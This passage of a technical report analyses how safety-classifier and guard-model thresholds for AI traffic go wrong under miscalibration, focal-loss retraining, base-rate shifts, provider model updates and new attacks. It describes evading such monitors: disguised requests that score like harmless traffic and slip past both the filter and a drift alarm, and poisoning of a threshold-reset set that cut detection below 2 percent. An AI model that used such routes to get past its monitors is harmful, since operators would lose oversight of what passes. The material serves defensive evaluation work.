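Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, work out the price of that assumption when it is false. Let c(q) be the calibration curve, meaning the share of inputs with score q that are harmful. Let t be the threshold on the raw score and t* the threshold from the cost rule. Compared with a filter that applies t* to c(q), the raw filter loses

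(c_false + c_miss) × |c(q) − t*|

per input with score q if the two filters decide differently, and nothing if they agree.

This formula does not include the gap between the score and the true frequency. Suppose blocking a harmless input loses 1 unit and passing a harmful one loses 9, so that t* is 0.1, and a filter applies 0.1 to its raw scores. If 15 percent of the inputs with a score of 0.4 are harmful, the score is off by 25 percentage points, but both values are above 0.1, so blocking is still right and the error loses nothing. If 4 percent of the inputs with a score of 0.12 are harmful, the score is off by only 8 points, but the filter blocks inputs it should pass and loses an average of 0.6 units more on each than if it had passed them.

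Moving the threshold can remove the whole loss. If the calibration curve rises with the score, the operator can set the threshold at the raw score where c(q) equals t*. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this works as well as recalibrating, and that no other rule based on the score alone does better. Moving the threshold doesn't reduce the labelled data needed, because both methods require the operator to estimate the calibration curve. They also prove that raw scores avoid this loss at every possible cost ratio only if they are calibrated. A company that runs one filter therefore needs only one well-placed threshold, while a vendor whose customers set thresholds from their own costs needs calibrated scores throughout the range.

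A second kind of loss remains after recalibration, because no threshold can separate prompts that have the same score. Suppose 3,000 prompts share a score and 30 percent of them are harmful. Half are ordinary security questions with a 2 percent chance of being harmful, and half are disguised requests with a 58 percent chance. At t* = 0.1 the filter blocks them all, although passing the security questions would save 1,200 units. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variance of the true probabilities among such inputs the grouping loss, and they bound the avoidable loss it causes. If the average true probability is t* and the variance is V, the avoidable loss per input is between (c_false + c_miss) × V and half of (c_false + c_miss) × √V. It shrinks as the average moves away from t*. Focal loss does not affect this avoidable loss in the ideal two-class case, because inputs that shared a score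 under cross-entropy still share one.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these results on hate speech, with six pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 values of t* from 0.01 to 0.99. They estimated the loss from miscalibration and compared it with the gain from isotonic regression, a recalibration method that fits the rising curve that best matches the labels. The squared correlation was 0.88, which is unsurprising because the two quantities are nearly the same. ECE and three other calibration measures correlated very poorly with the gain. This result is more informative, because it means an operator cannot tell from a guard's ECE whether recalibrating it would improve decisions at a particular threshold.

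Isotonic regression also gained more than the four other recalibration methods, so more elaborate recalibration offered little benefit. Retraining the last layer, or training a second classifier on the model's outputs and internal representation, gained more than isotonic regression because both can separate inputs with the same score. The second classifier could take about ten million times as much computation as isotonic regression. These experiments applied t* directly to the scores, so the results apply to operators who set thresholds from costs. Operators who tune a threshold on labelled data would gain less from recalibration.

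### A million prompts

The table divides a day's traffic for an imaginary filter into five groups. The last column gives the score of an ideal classifier trained with focal loss at gamma = 2, calculated from the score-to-probability map of Charoenphakdee and colleagues.

| Prompts | True probability | Harmful prompts | Focal-loss score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980,000 | 0.001 | 980 | 0.07 |
| 15,000 | 0.02 | 300 | 0.19 |
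| 3,000 | 0.3 | 900 | 0.42 |
| 1,500 | 0.95 | 1,425 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 0.999 | about 500 | 0.93 |

A miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the operator sets the threshold at 0.1. With calibrated scores, the filter blocks the last three groups. With focal-loss scores, it also blocks the 15,000 prompts in the second group.

| | Blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts blocked | Total cost |
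|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores, threshold 0.1 | 5,000 | 2,200 | 2,800 | 13,700 |
| Focal-loss scores, threshold 0.1 | 20,000 | 16,900 | 3,100 | 25,700 |
| Focal-loss scores, threshold 0.31 | 5,000 | 2,200 | 2,800 | 13,700 |

The filter catches 300 more harmful prompts and blocks 14,700 more harmless ones. The extra cost of 12,000 units matches the formula, which gives 10 × |0.02 − 0.1|, or 0.8 units, for each of the 15,000 prompts. A threshold of 0.31 restores every decision, because it is the focal-loss score for a true probability of 0.1.

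The filter's decisions don't change for the largest group, even though its scores are about 70 times too high, because 0.07 and 0.001 are both below the threshold. But at gamma = 3 this group would score about 0.13, and the filter would block all million prompts. The same would happen at gamma = 2 if a miss were weighted 19 times as heavily as a false alarm, which would lower the threshold to 0.05.

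At the other end of the range, the shift makes the filter too lenient. Suppose the operator also suspends accounts above 0.9. With calibrated scores, the 2,000 prompts in the last two groups lead to suspensions. With focal-loss scores, 1,500 of these prompts score 0.75 and no longer lead to suspensions, although 1,425 of them are harmful. Lowering the threshold to 0.69 restores those suspensions. If a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed one, the net harm from the error equals that of only 750 missed suspensions, because the prompts' true probability of 0.95 is close to the 0.9 threshold.

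The example favors cross-entropy over focal loss by assuming that cross-entropy produces calibrated scores. Suppose instead that its scores are overconfident and need a temperature of 2.7 to correct them. The third group then scores 0.09 instead of 0.3, and a filter with a threshold of 0.1 passes 900 harmful prompts that it should block. If focal loss with gamma = 2 cancelled this overconfidence, the same filter would block those prompts if it used the focal-loss scores.

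Errors of this size do occur. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a language model as a moderator on 142,658 comments without training it for the task. When the model gave a comment a 97 percent chance of being toxic, an average of only 49 percent of human raters called it toxic. An operator who removed comments scored above 0.9 would have removed many on which the raters were evenly split. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE on natural traffic from 33 to 13 percent. Much of the remaining error may come from differences between kinds of comment, which a single calibration curve cannot correct.

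### Where the shift does no harm

An operator who tunes the threshold on the new model's own scores does not need to know about the shift. A search for the threshold with the lowest cost, or for one that blocks 0.2 percent of harmless prompts, would find 0.31 for the focal-loss scores in the example and make the same decisions as before. In practice, focal loss may also alter the ranking, and tuning takes data. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how much:

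n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

Here n is the number of harmless examples needed to measure a false-positive rate p to within a relative error r. Measuring a rate of 0.1 percent to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000 examples.

A threshold of 0.5 is also safe if the developers used no class weight, because an ideal focal-loss score lies on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability. Temperature scaling also keeps each score on the same side of 0.5. Hu found that it changed none of the moderators' labels, which came from comparing two options, equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5. At any other fixed threshold, temperature scaling can change decisions.

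However, 0.5 may be the wrong threshold to begin with. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guards in Southeast Asian languages, the F1 of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds. If a developer retrained one of these guards with focal loss at gamma = 2 and kept the threshold at 0.1, the filter would in theory block everything with more than a 0.3 percent chance of being harmful.

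An operator can also safely use the scores to send a fixed share of inputs to reviewers, provided those inputs are the ones with the lowest confidence. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the items, the error rate of Gemma 2 9B fell from 17.3 percent to 8.4 percent on the rest. Temperature scaling keeps the items in the same order of confidence, as does focal loss without class weights in the ideal two-class case. A class weight changes this order because it moves the scores of harmful and harmless inputs by different distances from 0.5.

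### Thresholds kept after retraining

If a team retrains its classifier with focal loss but keeps the old threshold, the shift in scores has its full effect on the filter's decisions, even if the team had tuned that threshold carefully. No published test isolates the effect of this change of loss on a harm filter. The closest measurement comes from *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, which studied small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The experimenters set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later version and changed nothing else.

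In one test, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent while the AUROC fell by less than 0.006. Across 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, where the share of harmful prompts that the filter caught also dropped from 73.8 to 36.5 percent. A check based on the AUROC flagged none of the 18 tests.

A new underlying model caused these errors, but they arise in the same way as with focal loss, because the scores moved while the ranking hardly changed. The mean and spread of the harmless prompts' scores explained most of the change in the false-positive rate. In a planned test of 63 cases, estimates based on both were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for estimates based on the mean alone. Focal loss changes the mean and the spread because it raises low scores and squeezes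 all the scores together.

Scoring 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels. The reset did not always restore detection. In the test with the largest rise, the filter caught 35.1 percent of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6 percent before the update.

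Changing every threshold is harder when several systems use the same score. One product may block at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, raise an alert at 1 percent and escalate at 10 percent. Berlin's solution is to convert each new model's scores to a fixed scale before anyone uses them. A converted score of 0.3 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a score of 0.5 to a rate of 0.1 percent, and a score of 0.7 to a rate of 0.01 percent. The conversion depends on where a score ranks among the scores of harmless inputs, so it removes any shift that preserves the ranking, including the shift that focal loss would ideally cause.

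Berlin tested the method on credit card fraud. At the first three of those four rates, the measured rate on new transactions was within a relative 2.3 percent of its target. But the converted scores are not probabilities of harm, so an operator cannot compare them with a threshold from the cost rule.

### Shared thresholds, combined scores and review bands

A single threshold for several harm categories works in the ideal case if every category has the same gamma and no class weight. One version of the Polish classifier Baszta, described earlier, used class weights between 0.82 and 0.94. If each weight was an ordinary alpha, a score of 0.5 would ideally mean an 18 percent chance of harm in one category and 6 percent in another. A shared threshold would then unintentionally treat the categories very differently.

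Combining scores can multiply the error. Suppose a classifier has five independent categories, and a prompt has a 1 percent chance of falling into each. The chance that it falls into at least one is

1 − 0.99^5

or about 5 percent. Focal loss with gamma = 2 gives each category a score of 0.15, and the same calculation gives 1 − 0.85^5, or 56 percent. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 on the combined score would block this prompt.

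Averaging focal-loss scores from two classifiers can change how prompts rank. Suppose the two classifiers' true probabilities are 0.999 and 0.02 for one prompt, and 0.6 and 0.5 for another. The calibrated averages are 0.51 and 0.55, so the second prompt ranks higher. The focal-loss averages are 0.56 and 0.52, which reverses the order. Moving the threshold on the average cannot undo this, so the operator has to correct each score before combining them.

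A review band has two thresholds, and focal loss can push inputs into the band from both sides. In the million-prompt example, suppose the filter passes prompts below 0.1, blocks those above 0.9 and sends the rest to human reviewers. The reviewers get 3,000 prompts with calibrated scores and 19,500 with focal-loss scores. Of those 19,500, 15,000 have only a 2 percent chance of being harmful. If the reviewers can handle only 3,000 a day, harmful prompts will wait behind thousands of harmless ones.

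### Crowded scores

A threshold can separate two inputs only if their scores differ. Overconfident classifiers place many inputs so close to 0 or 1 that rounding makes their scores equal. If scores are logged to three decimal places, every logit above 7.6 is recorded as 1.000. In the single-precision arithmetic common in machine learning, the sigmoid returns exactly 1 for logits above about 17, and in half precision it does so for logits above about 8. Suppose 3 percent of harmless prompts score exactly 1. The operator then cannot get a false-positive rate of 1 percent, because the strictest usable threshold already flags 3 percent.

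Storing the logit avoids this rounding. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined language models that answer yes or no when checking an AI agent's memory. The probabilities of "yes" clustered near 1. The difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" ranked the answers in the same order but kept nearly tied answers distinguishable. For Qwen, the experimenters tuned a threshold on this difference.

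The experimenters instead took the likelier answer for Gemma and Llama, which put nearly all the probability on one answer. In a sample of Gemma's outputs, the less likely answer had a median probability of one in ten billion, and the experimenters ruled out rounding as the cause. Extra decimal places help only if the small differences they preserve still reflect how likely the input is to be harmful.

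The reasoning guard that Na tested had this problem at a strict threshold, because nearly all its scores were at 0 or 1. When the false-positive rate was capped at 1 percent, the guard kept only about 10 percent of its recall. Storing logits would probably not help, because the verdict's logits mostly measure whether the verdict agrees with the reasoning the guard has already written.

True probabilities of 0.9990 and 0.9999 both round to 1.00 at two decimal places. Focal loss at gamma = 2 would turn them into ideal scores of about 0.93 and 0.97, which remain distinct after rounding, but storing logits also preserves the difference and doesn't require retraining.

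### When the base rate changes

Suppose a wave of attacks brings ten times as many harmful prompts of the kinds in the million-prompt example, while harmless traffic stays the same. The true odds of harm rise tenfold in every group. The second group's probability of harm rises from 2 percent to 17 percent, so the filter should now block it. But the classifier gives these prompts the same scores as before, so the filter still passes them, whether the operator calibrated the scores and set the threshold at 0.1 or tuned the threshold on last month's data. If harmful traffic instead falls to a tenth of its original level, the third group's probability drops from 30 percent to 4 percent, and the filter keeps blocking prompts it should pass.

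When the amount of harmful traffic changes, a threshold that meets a target false-positive rate still meets it, and recall stays the same. But precision, which is 56 percent in the example with a correctly placed threshold, rises to 93 percent with ten times the harmful traffic and falls to 11 percent with a tenth of it. Meeting the target therefore does not minimise the weighted total of false positives and missed harmful items.

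An operator who knows the new base rate can correct a calibrated score by adding a constant to its logit. For a tenfold rise in the odds, the constant is log(10), or 2.3. Adding 2.3 to a raw focal-loss logit overcorrects, because focal loss has already compressed the logits. The second group's score would rise from 0.19 to 0.70, which the score-to-probability map converts to a 91 percent chance of harm instead of the correct 17 percent. The operator has to convert the score to a probability before adjusting for the base rate.

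The same problem arises when estimating the base rate from the scores. Across the million prompts, the calibrated scores average 0.4 percent, the true share of harmful prompts, while the focal-loss scores average more than 7 percent.

The effect of a change in the mix of labels on a fixed threshold depends on the size of the change. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) altered the mix in several text classification tasks, including one on hate speech, after fixing a confidence threshold so that each model decided 80 percent of the original cases itself. Under moderate changes, the threshold's coverage and error rate stayed nearly the same.

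The jump from a balanced test set to real traffic is larger. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a small classifier that judges whether an AI model has watched enough of a video to answer a question. The classifier's threshold came from data with equal numbers of both labels. On seven test sets where only 13 to 29 percent of cases were positive, accuracy was 23 points lower than with the best threshold. Eight labelled videos were enough to close most of that gap. On balanced test sets, where there was almost no gap, using eight labels made accuracy worse. The change is more extreme for harm filters, since developers often test on balanced data and harmful prompts may be well under 1 percent of traffic.

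Hu also calculated which general-purpose model would have the lowest weighted error at different base rates of harmful content. OLMo 2 7B did best when 5 percent of traffic or less was harmful, because it rarely flagged anything, though it missed 54 percent of harmful items. The published error rates also imply that, at a base rate of 1 percent and with misses and false alarms weighted equally, blocking nothing would produce fewer errors than using any of these models. The benchmark's harmless items are probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so this comparison overstates the false alarms. Still, it illustrates how poorly a threshold of 0.5 on uncorrected scores can work when little of the traffic is harmful.

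Some operators prefer to fix the share of all traffic that the filter flags, which requires no labels. This fails when the base rate rises. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested a version in which the threshold kept its rank among unlabelled prompts after a model update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1 to 5 percent over the same period, the filter caught 21 to 32 percent of them, compared with 37 to 71 percent before. When the share rose to 25 percent, it caught 4 to 7 percent. The harmful prompts took up the top ranks and pushed the threshold above most of their scores.

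### New attacks

Unlike a change in the base rate, a new attack can change the scores that harmful prompts receive. Suppose 10,000 harmful requests in disguise join the million prompts, and the classifier gives them the same score as the 980,000 most harmless ones. About 1.1 percent of the enlarged group is now harmful. This is below the cost rule's threshold of 0.1, or 10 percent, so passing the whole group still gives the lowest expected loss that the score allows, and the operator misses every attack. Neither recalibration nor a new threshold helps, because the loss comes entirely from grouping the attacks with harmless prompts under one score, so the classifier has to learn to recognise the attack.

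Operators may not notice for some time when a classifier's accuracy falls. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that the classifier gives no error signal, since correct labels usually arrive days or weeks later. Leong instead compared the latest 100 scores with a stored reference and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. This method detected 87 percent of simulated traffic changes, on average about 40 inputs after they began. Most of the new inputs in these tests were harmful prompts arriving in harmless traffic, which makes the change easy to see in the scores. The 10,000 disguised requests would not trigger this alarm, because they score the same as the traffic around them. Varied ordinary traffic also raised the false-alarm rate more than fivefold unless Leong set the alarm using representative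 data.

An attacker can also tamper with the data used to set the threshold. In the tests with model updates, the experimenters put ten high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000 supposedly harmless ones used to reset the threshold for a 1 percent false-positive rate. The new threshold was above the score of every harmless prompt in the set, and the filter then caught less than 2 percent of harmful prompts.

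## How filters choose their thresholds in practice

Operators set thresholds in four main ways. Some keep a fixed default, and some tune a value on labelled data. Others rely on what the score is supposed to mean, such as a probability or a degree of severity, and many services let each customer choose. The table shows what would happen to an ideal two-class filter if its developers switched from cross-entropy to focal loss with gamma = 2 and no class weights, but kept the same threshold.

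| Source of the threshold | Example | True probability at which the filter blocks after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The likelier verdict | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Another fixed default | 0.8 | 0.976 |
| Tuning on the old model's scores | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| The cost rule, with a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| A customer's setting | 0.7 | 0.91 |

Retuning the threshold on the new scores would fix the problem in the third row. In the last two rows, someone chose the threshold for its meaning as a probability, so the operator has to recalibrate the scores or convert the threshold to the new scale.

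### Fixed defaults

A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" has a built-in threshold of 0.5, because the more likely word becomes the verdict. Researchers often compare guards on these default verdicts, as *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) does on public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard counts "Controversial" verdicts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. On ToxicChat prompts, the 8B version had an F1 of 81.3 percent in loose mode and 63.8 percent in strict mode. On Aegis 2.0, strict mode did better, with 86.2 percent against 82.4 percent. Focal loss would ideally leave the verdicts of both modes unchanged.

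Some filters come with default thresholds. The Coral Project, which makes software for comment sections, offers a plugin for Perspective API, a free Google service that scores comments for toxicity. The plugin rejects comments that score above 0.8 unless the site changes the setting. Microsoft's cloud service Azure sorts content into four severity levels. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, the default filter blocks text at medium severity and above, and images at low severity and above.

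### Thresholds tuned for F1

Many researchers pick the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data, as Mishra and colleagues did for their five classifiers. On a balanced test set, though, this method can produce a useless threshold.

Ding and colleagues built FlexBench, a test set of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 chatbot responses in five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. A strict policy allows only benign items, a moderate policy also allows the low tier, and a loose policy allows the moderate tier as well. The researchers used validation data to choose a new threshold for each guard under each policy. Half of the test items are benign and the other four tiers are equally common. These proportions determine the F1 of a filter that blocks everything, which the table compares with the published results, in percent.

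| | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking everything | 66.67 | 54.55 | 40.00 |
| WildGuard, responses | 66.67 | 54.55 | 74.61 |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 66.67 | 70.48 | 69.65 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 66.67 | 54.00 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, prompts | 83.01 | 75.23 | 67.06 |

Four of the guards' results match the first row to two decimal places, probably because the search set the threshold so low that each of these guards flagged every item. On real traffic with 1 percent harmful prompts, flagging everything would give an F1 of only 2 percent, so the search would never choose that threshold. An operator who tunes for F1 on a balanced benchmark should at least check how much harmless text the chosen threshold blocks.

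### Risk budgets

An operator can also set a limit on the false omission rate, the share of passed inputs that are harmful. Messoudi and Mansar compared three rules for choosing a threshold that keeps the rate within that limit while blocking as little harmless content as possible.

The naive rule uses the budget as the threshold. With a budget of 15 percent, the filter passes everything that scores below 0.15. If the scores are calibrated, fewer than 15 percent of the passed inputs are harmful, but if the scores are miscalibrated, the harmful share can exceed 15 percent.

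The empirical rule picks the threshold that blocks the fewest harmless examples in a labelled set, among those that stay within the budget on that set. It doesn't need calibrated scores, but it doesn't guarantee that the threshold will stay within the budget on new examples, because the search favours thresholds that did well on the labelled set by luck.

Learn Then Test adds a safety margin by testing thresholds in an order fixed in advance. For each one, it computes the probability of seeing so few harmful examples among those passed if the true rate equalled the budget. If that probability is 10 percent or less, it accepts the threshold and moves to the next; otherwise it stops. For example, with 100 passed examples and a budget of 15 percent, it accepts a threshold only if at most 10 of them are harmful. The chance that the procedure accepts any threshold that breaks the budget is at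 most 10 percent. This holds for uncalibrated scores too, but only if the labelled examples are an independent random sample of the traffic the filter will face.

Messoudi and Mansar tested the rules on 47 combinations of model and dataset, each with six budgets from 5 to 50 percent, for a total of 282 settings. Four of the six datasets concern harmful content, and the other two concern document relevance.

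| | Naive | Empirical | Learn Then Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings with a measurable result | 250 | 209 | 153 |
| Share of these over budget on test data | 42.0% | 51.7% | 7.8% |
| Average excess, in percentage points | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Largest excess, in percentage points | 73.3 | 8.6 | 3.5 |

The empirical rule went over budget most often, but usually by a small amount. Its thresholds sit close to the limit, so its test results were about as likely to be above the limit as below it. The naive rule went over by far larger amounts. Learn Then Test found no acceptable threshold in 129 settings, and at the 5 percent budget it found one for only 10 of the 47 combinations. Its guarantee covers every attempt, including those that found no threshold, so its failure rate was 12 in 282, or 4.3 percent, compared with the guaranteed limit of 10 percent.

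The naive rule can err in either direction. The table shows two cases with a budget of 15 percent.

| | Harmful share of what passed, naive | Harmless prompts passed, naive | Harmful share, Learn Then Test | Harmless prompts passed, Learn Then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B on Aegis | 38.4% | 93.2% | 11.5% | 60.7% |
| Jev on WildGuardMix | 3.3% | 68.7% | 12.8% | 96.8% |

Focal loss would make the naive rule block more inputs. At gamma = 2, an ideal score of 0.15 means a 1 percent chance of harm, so a filter with a 15 percent budget would block every input with more than a 1 percent chance of harm. The other two rules would block the same inputs as before if the operator reran them with candidate thresholds suited to the new scores.

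These budgets are also much looser than they seem. Between 44 and 67 percent of the items in the four harm datasets are harmful, but if only 1 percent of real traffic is harmful, a filter that passes everything meets a 5 percent budget. An operator therefore has to set the budget well below the base rate.

### Scores described as probabilities

OpenAI has changed how it describes its moderation scores. Its older documentation told developers not to interpret them as probabilities, according to a forum answer that repeats the wording (*OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*). In September 2024, OpenAI released a new model and announced that its scores "more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, defines each score as the model's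 confidence that the input contains content in the category.

None of these pages gives calibration figures. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) reports how well the model ranks content in each category, with an AUPRC from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A developer who wants to use the cost rule therefore has to check the scores' calibration on their own traffic.

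OpenAI also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category without stating the thresholds, which are apparently not all 0.5. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer describes an image flagged for violence with a score of 0.35. In OpenAI's example, an image scores 0.38 for graphic violence and is not flagged for it. If both results came from the same version of the model, the two categories have different thresholds.

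Google Cloud's text moderation service returns what Google calls a "probability (confidence) score" (*google.cloud.language v2.types.ModerateTextRequest.ModelVersion*). The service's second version adds a severity score for some categories.

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, normalised the service's scores on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service. Suppose a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of toxicity on that dataset. On a site where only 5 percent of comments are toxic, the same score would mean about a 17 percent chance, because the odds of toxicity are 19 times lower. This assumes that the site's toxic and non-toxic comments each resemble those in the dataset. If the site rejected comments scoring above 0.8,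 it would reject some that are probably harmless. Hartmann and colleagues also found that researchers often chose thresholds study by study without explaining them.

### Scores described as severity

A severity score is not the probability of a violation. A classifier can be almost certain that a comment is a mild insult, in which case the comment very likely violates a strict policy but isn't severe. The cost rule needs a probability, so an operator can't put a severity score into it.

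Ding and colleagues trained their own guard, FlexGuard, to write out a severity score from 0 to 100. They first had a larger language model score the training examples with a written rubric that gives each of the five tiers a range of 20 points, then rescaled the scores so that examples labelled safe lie between 0 and 40 and examples labelled unsafe between 40 and 100. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning with a reward that falls as FlexGuard's score moves away from the target. They call the resulting scores calibrated, by which they mean that the scores agree with severity and with the labels, not that 80 percent of items scored 80 are harmful.

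The rubric sets thresholds of 20 for the strict policy, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose, so no further data is needed to choose them. Ding and colleagues compared these with thresholds tuned for F1 on validation data. The table gives F1 in percent, first for the rubric threshold and then for the tuned one.

| | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80.63 → 83.99 | 83.60 → 83.08 | 76.63 → 78.26 | 80.29 → 81.78 |
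| Responses | 75.81 → 75.81 | 83.22 → 82.68 | 77.03 → 82.38 | 78.69 → 80.29 |

Tuning the thresholds improved performance by about 1.5 points on average, and nearly all of the gain on responses came from the loose policy. Under the moderate policy, the tuned thresholds did slightly worse on the test data. The rubric is therefore a reasonable starting point for an operator without labelled examples.

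Part of the remaining gap may come from the rescaling, which moves some scores into another tier. For example, if an example labelled unsafe has an original score of 30, in the low tier, its rescaled score is 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58, in the moderate tier. Still, the rescaled scores agreed with human annotators slightly more often than the original scores.

The focal-loss formulas do not predict how FlexGuard's scores would shift, because each score is a number the model writes, not the probability of a verdict. A developer who used focal loss in FlexGuard's fine-tuning stage would have to measure the effect on the scores.

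### Settings the customer chooses

*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes an open-source filter that lets customers send a threshold with every request. The score comes from the first token of the guard model's answer, as in Llama Guard. A bank and a creative-writing site can use the same model with different thresholds and lists of forbidden categories.

The customer can enter a threshold or choose a named level, which sets it to 0.3 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 0.7 (high). These names are easy to misread. Wang and Li write that higher sensitivity means acting on weaker signs of harm, which requires a lower threshold, but their "high" level has the highest threshold and so blocks the least. If the developers retrained the guard with focal loss at gamma = 2, the three levels would ideally correspond to true probabilities of 0.09, 0.5 and 0.91. Customers on the low level would then see more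 blocking, and those on the high level less, even if they kept the same settings.

Qwen3Guard writes its verdict as structured text, but Ding and colleagues, like Messoudi and Mansar, computed scores from its verdict tokens. Wang and Li's argument that this format prevents operators from tuning a threshold is therefore too strong.

Azure gives customers a coarser choice. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* lists four severity levels (0, 2, 4 and 6) and suggests a lower threshold for children's games than for adults' games. Customers are supposed to count false positives and false negatives on their own data and adjust the threshold until the balance suits them. With only four levels, they may find that one threshold blocks too much and the next too little. If Microsoft computes the levels from a finer internal score, a shift in that score would move some content from one level to another, and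 customers could not correct for it with a small change in the threshold.

### When the provider changes the model

Most customers of a moderation service do not control when its classifier changes. OpenAI said in a forum post about its 2024 release, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, that thresholds set on one model "should work very similarly" on later ones. In its current guide, the company is more cautious and warns about recalibration.

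A developer who replied to the post compared the old and new models' scores for the same input:

| Category | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Hate | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Graphic violence | 0.46 | 0.18 |

A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have started to block this input for harassment. The comparison covers the move to calibrated scores, so it does not test OpenAI's promise about later models. The June 2026 data sheet still describes the 2024 model, which suggests that developers have had little chance to test that promise.

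Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text snippets, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark. Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, so sites that relied on it will need new thresholds for whatever classifier replaces it. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration.

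Azure customers have reported similar unexpected changes. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering*, reported that the filter blocked a prompt containing an incident report about 60 percent of the time in July but consistently passed it by mid-August, with the same settings. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft publishes no changelog for the filter and does not always announce updates. Lee (2026), in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, reported that inputs once rated high for violence were now rated low. One was a request for the latest IT news, so the lower rating was probably more accurate. Microsoft's support staff recommended filter settings but did not explain the change. Each report comes from a single customer, and neither establishes that Microsoft had updated the classifier.

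An operator can detect changes to a classifier's model, loss or settings by scoring a fixed set of prompts every day. A sudden shift in the scores is a reason to check the thresholds.

### Checks after changing the loss

A team that retrains its classifier with focal loss can score the same recent traffic with the old and new models. The difference in errors between the two filters comes entirely from inputs that only one of them flags, so reviewers should label those first.

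If anyone uses the scores as probabilities, the team should then recalibrate them on recent labelled traffic, with Platt scaling if it used class weights and a single temperature if not. The team also needs to reset every threshold on the new scores, including those for review, for account suspensions and for each harm category. It should check each threshold on different examples from those used to choose it, or the check will have the same flaw as the empirical rule.

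Calibration is worth checking separately on inputs that score near the threshold. If the cost rule puts the threshold at a true probability of 0.1 and the scores are calibrated, about 20 of 200 inputs from a narrow band around it should be harmful, and the count would usually fall between 12 and 28. With uncorrected focal-loss scores at gamma = 2, the expected count near a threshold of 0.1 is below one. A sample of 200 would reveal this error, while an overall ECE might hide it.

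Checking a very low false-positive rate takes more data. Messoudi and Mansar give a formula for the smallest sample that can certify a limit on harmful content among passed inputs, and the same arithmetic works for false alarms. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing no false alarm among n harmless prompts is 0.999^n. To get this below 5 percent, the operator needs

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.999)

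or 2,995 harmless prompts. If the filter flags none of them, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent. By comparison, Microsoft suggests starting an evaluation with 50 items per category. Even if all 50 were harmless and none set off the filter, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent at the same level of confidence.

At the minimum sample size of 2,995, a single false alarm fails the test, even if it occurred by chance. Larger samples can allow a few false alarms. The last column gives the probability that a good filter, with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, passes.

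| False alarms allowed | Harmless prompts needed | Chance that the good filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 77% |

A realistic target is therefore about 10,000 to 17,000 harmless prompts. Berlin's rule requires 64,000 because it is for measuring the rate to within a quarter of its value, whereas this test only shows that the rate is below a limit.

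To measure a filter's false positive rate, reviewers can draw a random sample of recent traffic. They need to label only the inputs the filter flags, since these include every false alarm. If 0.4 percent of traffic is harmful, a sample of 17,000 prompts contains about 70 harmful ones, and a filter that meets its target flags fewer than 100 inputs. Treating every unflagged prompt as harmless changes the measured rate by less than half a percent of its value.

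Misses are harder to count because they are in the traffic that the filter passed. To show with 90 percent confidence that less than 0.1 percent of that traffic is harmful, reviewers would have to read 2,302 randomly chosen prompts from it and find none harmful.
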